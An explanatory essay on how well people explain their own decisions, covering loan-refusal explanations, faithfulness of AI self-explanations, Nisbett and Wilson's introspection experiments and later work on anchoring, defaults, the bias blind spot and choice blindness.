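# How well people can explain their own decisions, and how much explanation to ask of AI systems

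## What does it mean to explain a decision?

An explanation of a decision is an account of why a person or a system decided one way and not another. An account given by the decider is a self-explanation. Judges, doctors and lenders give self-explanations as part of their work, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied how often such accounts are right. Software now makes or prepares many of the same decisions, and language models can write an account of their own output on request. This raises the questions of how well people can explain their own decisions and, given the answer, how much explanation they should ask of machines.

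### A refused loan

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, started her current job six months ago and once missed a payment on an earlier debt, and she asks why. In one version of the case, a loan officer read her file and decided. In the other, a machine-learning model (a program that derives its rules from past lending records) computed a score, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below a pass mark.

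A causal explanation states what actually produced the refusal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Nobody wants the whole history, and which part to give depends on the question. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The applicant might mean "why a refusal rather than an approval?", "why me, when my neighbour on the same salary got a loan?", or "why now, when you lent to me last year?" Her recent change of job might answer the third question, but it wouldn't answer the second if the neighbour is also new in his job.

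A true cause can also fail to explain a decision. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss a bank that refuses an applicant and tells her the algorithm's output was "no". That may well be a reason for the refusal, but it gives her no more insight than "because I said so" gives a child who wants another sweet. They hold that a reason is an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way.

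A justification states reasons that would make the refusal acceptable, whether or not they produced it. Legal writers sometimes use "justification" more strictly. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, so that a court first names the main factors in its ruling and then shows why they make the ruling right and just. In practice, a statement can easily justify a decision without giving its cause. Suppose the officer tells the applicant, "Your income is too low for the amount you want." The bank's policy sets a minimum income for a loan of that size and she falls below it, so the sentence justifies the refusal. But if the officer refused her because of her address, and regularly bends the income rule for people from better streets, the same sentence is false as a causal explanation. If he had said "I don't lend to people from that estate", he would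 have given the cause but no justification.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The income figures in the loan case come from their paper, where an applicant earning £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. This describes how the outcome depends on facts outside the decider, so a bank can say it without anyone understanding how the model works inside. The officer's remark about income fails this test as well, if he would have refused her because of her address whatever she earned.

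These explanations can diverge even when nobody hides anything. Suppose the bank's model is a scorecard that adds one point for each £1,000 of income and one for each month in the current job, up to 24, and subtracts ten for each missed payment. The pass mark is 41. The applicant scores 30 + 6 − 10 = 26. On £45,000 she would score 41 and pass, so the counterfactual about income is true. Without the missed payment she would score 36 and still fail. The bank can therefore truthfully tell her that the missed payment counted against her, which is a partial causal explanation, but not that she would have got the loan without it.

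American credit rules require a different kind of explanation. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) described them, lenders must give the actual "principal reasons" for a refusal, in practice no more than four, in phrases that can be as short as "length of employment". One method in the official guidance compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and picks the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 32 points for income, 12 for time in the job and −2 for missed payments, the applicant's shortfalls would be 2, 6 and 8. The bank's notice would list the missed payment first, although it is the only one of the three factors that could not have changed the decision by itself.

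Barocas and colleagues place principal reasons closer to justification, because they tell the applicant what the lender held against her, and counterfactuals closer to practical guidance. An applicant who hears only about the £45,000 does not learn about the missed payment. The guidance can also mislead her, because the figure holds only if everything else stays the same. If she reaches £45,000 by changing employer, her months in the job go back to zero and she scores 35.

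### One decision, or the decider's rules

All of this concerns a single refusal, but a regulator might want to know how the bank decides in general. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare this general kind of explanation to explaining gravity or how to bake a cake, where you give the rules without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. People who ask about a decision usually want to know about that particular decision. The paper says a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

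Someone can know one level without knowing the other. The £45,000 threshold applies only to this applicant, and somebody with two years in the job and no missed payments passes the same scorecard on £17,000. Similarly, an officer who can recite the lending policy word for word may still be quite wrong about what he did with this file.

### Faithful explanations and interpretable models

AI researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible when people find it convincing. In the terms of the loan case, a faithful explanation is a true causal explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

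Jacovi and Goldberg add that usefulness doesn't prove an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The system would help users, since odd highlighting would warn them off bad answers, even though every highlight misstates what the model used. They also think strict faithfulness is too much to demand, because any explanation shorter than the process itself leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which decisions.

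One way to get faithfulness is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The scorecard is an example. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives a strict version of this idea, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model's size therefore matters as much as its type. A scorecard with ten thousand lines would fail this test, and Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

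A large neural network fails outright, even though the bank's engineers can print every number in it and reproduce the refusal exactly. The −10 on the scorecard can be understood by itself, because it is the number of points deducted for a missed payment. In a typical network, the first layer mixes income, time in the job and everything else into hundreds of sums, the next layer mixes those sums, and so on through many layers. What any one number does depends on a great many others, and usually no single number stands for "missed payment". Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares this with the physics of fluids, where useful equations of flow ignore the individual particles. The network's numbers are likewise too detailed to explain the refusal. Somebody has to summarise them, and a summary short enough to read must leave out more as the network grows.

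Explanations of such a network's decisions are normally post hoc, meaning that the decider or a separate tool produces them after the decision. One common tool is a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that imitating a model is not the same as describing it. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could closely match the predictions using a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model itself. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends building interpretable models from the start.

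That argument counts against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The statement about £45,000 is much narrower, and it can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands. True statements of this kind may still need translating. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data-protection law, includes a credit case in which the counterfactual amounts to a checking-account value above 0.50, when the applicant's was at most 0.16. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that somebody has to check.

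Human self-explanations are usually post hoc too. Lipton observes that people may decide by one process and explain by another, and some writers go further and call people as opaque as machines. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a similar situation in language models. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a further computation with that answer as an input, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. An explanation given afterwards can still be correct, but its sincerity and fluency are not evidence that it is.

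### How to check a self-explanation

The usual check is to test the counterfactual by changing one factor, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the effect on the decision with the reasons the decider gives. For the loan officer, this means submitting the same file with a different address. If the refusal turns into an approval, the address mattered, and a faithful account would mention it.

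*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a question about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a language model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful, but when the tester inserts the word "secretly", it answers that Jordan wants the credit. The tester changed nothing else, so an explanation that ignores the secrecy has left out the cause. Each such pair of cases has four possible outcomes.

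| | Decider mentions the factor | Decider does not mention it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the factor changes the decision | true report | missed cause |
| Changing the factor makes no difference | false report | correct omission |

Grading how well someone explains their decisions takes many pairs of cases, and we have to count how often they mention a factor both when it changed the decision and when it didn't. Suppose an officer sees 100 pairs of files, and the address changes his decision in 20 of them. He mentions the address in 15 of those 20 pairs, but also in 20 of the 80 where it made no difference. Cheah and colleagues' measure is the correlation between influence and mention, which here is only about 0.42. An officer who blamed the address every time would score zero on this measure, even though he would catch all 20 real cases.

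The second decision must also be independent of the first. An officer who remembers the original file may stick to his refusal to be consistent, so experimenters often give the two versions to different people. This shows what influenced the group on average, but not what influenced any one member. A tester can avoid this problem with a language model, because the same model can judge both versions without remembering the first. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls for putting the changed case to the model in a new context window, meaning a session that contains no trace of the earlier answer. The same procedure can check a counterfactual offered by the decider. If the officer claims that £45,000 would have been enough, the tester can submit the file with that figure and see whether it is still refused.

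A yes-or-no test like this finds only the factors that change the decision. The applicant is still refused when testers delete the missed payment, so the test would show no influence, even though the missed payment lowered her score by ten points. Testers can detect more of these influences when the decider gives a score or rating instead of a verdict.

The comparison cannot show how the decider arrived at the explanation. Eftekharizadeh notes that when a model omits a factor that changed its answer, the computation behind the explanation may never have involved that factor, or may have used it without naming it, and that the text looks the same either way. Correct explanations are ambiguous too. A loan officer who says that income mattered may know this by introspection (first-person access to his own mental processes), or he may infer it, as any outsider would, from knowing that lenders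 care about income. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to have outsiders read the same file and guess the officer's reasons, then test whether his explanation is more accurate than their guesses.

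## Do people notice what influences their choices?

In the highly influential psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people who explain a decision correctly have worked out its likely cause much as a stranger would.

Psychologists had spent years changing people's behaviour with small manipulations, but had hardly ever published what the participants themselves said about it. Nisbett and Wilson had unpublished interviews from two such experiments. In one, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. The experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. The group did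 take four times as much current as the others. When an interviewer asked why, a typical participant said he had built radios as a boy and had maybe got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When told the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably would react that way, but that they themselves had not.

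Experiments like this involve deception and unusual situations, so Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies on more ordinary judgments.

### The stockings and other experiments

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look. In a companion study, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also favored those on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found both results by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments.

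In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to bring a particular target word to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still remember nearly all the pairs.

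Some of these students were right, because the doubling implies that about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who were influenced. The results ranged from 0% to 244%, which means that for some words no one reported the influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported an influence as were influenced.

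In a third study, students got the direction of cause and effect wrong. Each watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

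People also say they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect on them. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of the scene's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale between the two versions, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall. The saw had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Others saw the film out of focus, which also made no difference, and most of them correctly said so.

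I would put less weight on these last results than on the stocking experiment. The passage could have strengthened the scene for some readers and weakened it for others, leaving the average unchanged. The experimenter also apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may have picked up on what the experimenter seemed to expect.

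### The theory of plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson use a single theory to explain why people miss real causes of their choices and report false ones. When someone is asked why she did something, she can consider only the causes that come to mind, and she judges how plausible it is that each would produce that kind of response. This judgment may draw on an explicit rule (people stop because the light has changed), her culture's assumptions about motives, or her own experience. If none of these helps, she may rely on a loose resemblance between cause and effect. She then reports the cause that seems most plausible, and the process feels to her like introspection.

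In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of a sensible answer, and checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

The theory predicts that people will explain themselves correctly when the real cause is memorable and seems plausible. If a stranger hits you, you will correctly explain why you dislike him. People miss the effect of where stockings sit on a table because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason for finding them well made. Accuracy should also fall with time, because people forget what was present and fill the gaps with stock explanations. Outsiders who share the same ideas about causes should make the same guesses as the person who decided.

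Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment from the 1977 paper. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each fact had affected each judgment. Outsiders who never saw a file answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

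| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, readers explained their judgments of intelligence very well, because everyone knows academic credentials are supposed to count. But the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the readers' accurate reports were no evidence that they were aware of what had influenced them.

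Comparing readers with outsiders seems right to me, but this experiment does it weakly. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. With five points, the conventional 95% margin around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90, so the data can't distinguish no insight from a great deal of it. Averaging also hides how each reader was affected, which is what an insider might know. Suppose the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to half the readers and put off the other half by the same amount, and every reader correctly reported her own reaction. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. Outsiders who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match both averages exactly, yet be wrong about every reader.

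Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know things about themselves that others don't. A person knows what she was paying attention to, what she was trying to do and how she has reacted to similar things before, and this can make her explanations better than a stranger's. But Nisbett and Wilson distinguish knowing these contents of the mind from observing the process that turns them into a decision.

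Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge what their studies cannot show. They mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their predictions were often mistaken, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected to be irrelevant had one. But cases chosen this way still cannot show how often people's explanations are wrong in daily life. The factor they manipulated may have been only part of the cause, so participants who named something else may have named a more important part. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out that people could report accurately if they were interrupted in the middle of a decision or trained to watch their own thinking.

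### What the critics say

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that no evidence could refute the theory as stated, and that it never defined the mental "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They also found that several of the supporting studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the crisis-centre applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They recommended that psychologists study when people have such access, rather than whether they do.

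Smith and Miller also objected that the theory defines a cause in a way that makes it inaccessible to participants. Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain a version of this problem in *Verbal Reports as Data*. When different people see the two versions of a case, the cause can be found only by comparing them, and no participant remembers making that comparison. This is a good reason for participants not to know the cause, but it doesn't explain why so few of the shoppers said they didn't know.

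According to Ericsson and Simon, whatever a person attends to passes through short-term memory, and she can put it into words while it is there. A little later she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which takes effort. If she never attended to it, she can only infer it. On this account, many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were almost bound to produce inferences, because the experimenters often asked too late or asked how people would have reacted to something that hadn't happened. People could also easily answer some of the questions, such as "You took more shock than average, why do you suppose that was?", by offering a theory, without remembering anything.

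People report their influences much more accurately when experimenters ask at the time. In one study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorting cards stated their rule before each move, and in 34,408 trials only 11 placements differed from what they had said. But a rule that someone has just put into words is about the easiest influence to report, whereas people see the position of a stocking and have no reason to think about it.

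The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ericsson and Simon point out that their own model says people can report nearly the same things that Nisbett and Wilson accept people can know, such as the focus of their attention, their plans and the intermediate results of their thinking. Both sides would expect the shoppers to fail to identify what influenced their choices.

The psychologists Newell and Shanks reject that last conclusion in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They set out four conditions for a fair test of awareness. The test should be unaffected by things like the wish to please the experimenter, come as soon as possible after the decision, give people good cues for remembering, and ask about whatever actually drove the decision. They think the stocking study fails the last condition, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller.

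Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper switches to each new pair if it is at least as good as the previous one. Because the pairs are identical, she switches every time and ends up with the right-most. Position affects only the order in which she looks, and she judges quality at each step, so she can truthfully say that she chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show an unconscious influence, the interviewers would have had to ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another, but they didn't ask this.

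I think this is a better defense of the shoppers' honesty than of their explanations. A shopper who said "This pair seemed better made" may have accurately reported the thought that led to her choice. But the pairs were identical, and if someone had rearranged them before she arrived, she would probably have picked a different pair and praised that one instead. Her explanation leaves out the effect of position, so by the counterfactual test for self-explanations she missed a cause, even if she was right about what she was thinking.

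Newell and Shanks's second objection is a stronger challenge to the original theory. They cite several studies from the 1980s in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers could. Together with Smith and Miller's reanalysis, these studies make it hard to maintain that people are never better able than outsiders to explain their own responses. The evidence supports, at most, the weaker claim that they are sometimes no better able to do so.

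Newell and Shanks also argue that the research they review on decisions contains little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. They dispute the claim that people make better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking carefully. In a well-known experiment, 60% of people picked the best of several cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after careful thought. Newell and Shanks object that careful thought may simply have made people's choices worse. Showing that distraction helped would also require distracted people to choose better than people who chose immediately, and experiments have rarely found both results together.

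Other psychologists thought the review went too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the evidence is only as good as the measures of awareness, but say the review understates that evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious makes decisions for us, but worry that readers will conclude that unconscious influences don't exist.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the stocking study doesn't test introspection. In its view, sceptics wrongly expect introspection to observe the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. They also mistake reasoning about a decision, or remembering it, for introspection. If this is right, a shopper who is wrong about why she favoured the right-most pair may still have known what it was like to weigh the pairs up.

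This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is not much help to anyone who asks afterwards what caused a decision, because the person who made it then has to rely on memory and reasoning.

### Anchors and constructed preferences

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself. Nisbett and Wilson describe an early test of whether people notice this pull. Sixty students guessed how the average student at their university would behave in three experiments. Some first learned what one supposedly random participant had done. The information had a huge effect on guesses about some experiments and none on others. The students reported relying on it to a moderate degree every time, so their reports were unrelated to its actual influence.

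Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found that a number could affect people's estimates even when they weren't asked to compare the two. Students who had copied out pages of large numbers later gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, and the researchers concluded that it happens without people intending it or being aware of it. Brewer and Chapman (2002), in *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*, found that this kind of anchoring depended on small details of the procedure.

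Anchoring matters more to economists if it also changes what people will pay. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, an MIT lecture on psychology and economics, teaches the work of Nisbett and Wilson alongside an experiment that tested this. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. Depending on the product, students with numbers above the median stated prices 57% to 107% higher than students with numbers below it. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

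The same students were quite consistent about which products were worth more. Nearly all valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. A student could therefore give a good reason for paying more for the keyboard than for the trackball, but not for offering $56 rather than $16 for the keyboard. She could still have tried to explain her offer by describing the keyboard.

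Many psychologists conclude from results like these that people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice. On this view, a buyer decides how much she values something using whatever is in front of her, including the order of the options or a number she has just read, rather than recalling a value she already holds. The stockings seem to be an example. Nobody could have had a prior preference among four identical pairs, so shoppers had no earlier reason to report when the interviewer asked. This limits what we can conclude from the study about other purchases. Someone who goes out to buy black stockings and comes home with them did have a reason, and will probably report it correctly.

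It is unclear how much random numbers change the prices people name. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) reran another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) used an obviously random number with a large sample and found no effect on the price people put on a bottle of wine. The evidence that anchors affect factual estimates is much stronger. When Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated classic psychology experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total, anchors strongly affected answers to questions such as the height of Mount Everest.

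The size of this effect matters for judging people's explanations of their own choices. Ariely later wrote that his students laughed off the idea that their social security numbers had affected their bids. Many of them were wrong if the true effect is as large as in his experiment, but if it is as small as in the replications, most people in their position who say the same thing are right.

### Defaults

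A default is the option that takes effect if a person doesn't choose another. Defaults influence decisions more reliably than random numbers do. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research, though the effect varied a lot between studies.

Nisbett and Wilson assumed that if shoppers knew about an influence like position, they would correct for it and the effect would disappear. Researchers have tested this idea by telling people about a default, and the results mostly go against it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) gave about 750 people a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with different options already selected for different groups. They told some people about this before they filled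 in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still had an effect. Bruns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which people could give real money towards reducing carbon emissions. Telling them that the suggested amount might influence them did not noticeably weaken its effect.

These experiments show that people can be told about an influence and still follow it. They don't show whether people would have noticed it on their own, since the researchers pointed it out. They also don't show that following a disclosed default is a mistake. Some people may take the default as a recommendation, and they could accurately explain, "I left it as it was because that was the suggestion." Others may not care enough to change it. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they are aware of an influence, because the fact that it persists is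 poor evidence that they aren't.

### The bias blind spot

The people in the shock experiment thought that others might well have reacted to the pill but that they hadn't. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found this pattern across many common biases. They told Stanford students about eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. The students rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. Other surveys in the paper found a similar gap when students compared themselves with classmates and when airport travellers compared themselves with other travellers.

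Some people who say they are less biased than average are right, so another study in the same paper looked at people who had just shown signs of a particular bias. Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, and 79 of the 91 students in the study did so. The researchers described this tendency to them and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too favourably, while 50 said their ratings were accurate and 10 thought they had been too modest.

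One explanation is that people judge whether they are biased by searching their own thoughts for signs of unfairness, and find none, but judge whether others are biased by looking at what they do. Pronin and Kugler (2007) found support for this in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*. It fits well with the theory of plausible causes, since a person can't report a bias that leaves no trace in her thoughts. Vanity may also play a part. In *Self-Knowledge*, a 2004 review, Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn argue that people know themselves poorly partly because they want to avoid unwelcome facts and partly because much of their mental processing is inaccessible to them.

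The bias blind spot has replicated much better than the effect of random numbers on prices. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in preregistered experiments with 969 people in total, and again found that people rated themselves as clearly less prone to bias than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) compared these ratings with performance on standard tests of bias. People who scored higher on cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot, and people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

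## Do people give reasons for choices they did not make?

The stocking study could not show that any particular shopper gave a false reason, because the effect of position appeared only when Nisbett and Wilson added up everyone's choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden devised an experiment that can show this for individuals. The experimenter asks a participant to choose between two options, secretly swaps the chosen one for the other, and asks her why she chose it. If she gives a reason that fits only the option she rejected, the reason must be false. They call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the experiment as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but no research programme had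 taken up.

### The card trick

In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each hiding a second card that showed the other face. After the participant pointed at one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and sometimes had to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, it was a hidden card, showing the face the participant had just turned down.

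Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The researchers then asked everyone increasingly pointed questions, and finally told them about the trick and invited them to pick out the swapped faces. Participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting the picks of people who also pointed to faces that had not been swapped. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike, but did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a swap like this.

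Raters who didn't know which faces were swapped found the reasons given for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the other reasons. Some reasons fitted only the face the person had rejected, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were vague enough to fit either face. The experiment therefore shows that some people confabulated, but not that everyone who missed a swap did. It also shows that listeners can't rely on detail or confidence to tell a true reason from a false one.

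### Moral, political and religious opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which people usually care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, some of the statements had been reversed. The original versions were on a slip of paper that had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed ones underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

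Participants corrected 41% of the reversals immediately, usually saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The share detected rises to about 47% if it includes reversals where participants said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three independent raters agreed they had done so. People with more extreme opinions noticed more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversed answers at the very ends of the scale.

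These arguments are easier to explain than the praise for the wrong face. Most people have heard both sides of a debate like surveillance, so someone who sees her own mark next to a statement can easily think of arguments for it. Her answer may be a good justification for that view, but it is a false explanation of what caused her to make the mark she did.

The effect of these reversals on later opinions is less consistent. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers to a political survey before a Swedish general election so that their overall scores favoured the other side. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and up to 48% were then willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and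 colleagues, 2017) used political statements in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they didn't object to the changes. In *"I Once Was Blind"*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used choice blindness to manipulate religious attitudes.

Asking people for reasons may itself change their opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) had some participants confirm their altered answers and others also argue for them. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, both groups' opinions had still shifted, considerably more so among those who had given arguments.

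### Ignorance or politeness?

These experiments mostly count a swap as unnoticed if the participant doesn't mention it. The psychologists Moore and Haggard objected in 2006 that participants might notice a swap and keep quiet. Hall and colleagues doubt that many do, because participants who missed a swap seem genuinely surprised when they learn about it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the picture they had rejected in eight of 30 rounds. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and showed them all the pairs again. Participants then identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had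 also widened at unmentioned swaps.

Neither result proves that they noticed at the time. Someone who remembers talking about one picture but sees that she prefers the other can work out later that the computer must have swapped them. Pupils also widen with mental effort, which is how Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) explained a similar result. Stronger evidence is that 30 of the 41 brought up the wrong pictures when the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, before anyone told them about the swaps.

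Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they were playing along, they weren't confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give.

Grassi and colleagues' case is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white portraits like those in the original study. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and wrongly identified about 9% of the unswapped pairs as swaps. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor later identified. Some may have noticed and then forgotten, since people are bad at remembering strangers' faces, but many may never have noticed.

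| Experiment | Swaps mentioned at the time | Mentioned then or identified later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% | at most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 41% | 47% |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

The number of swaps probably explains part of the difference in the middle column. Grassi and colleagues' participants each saw eight swaps, and they objected more often as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment objected to the first swap.

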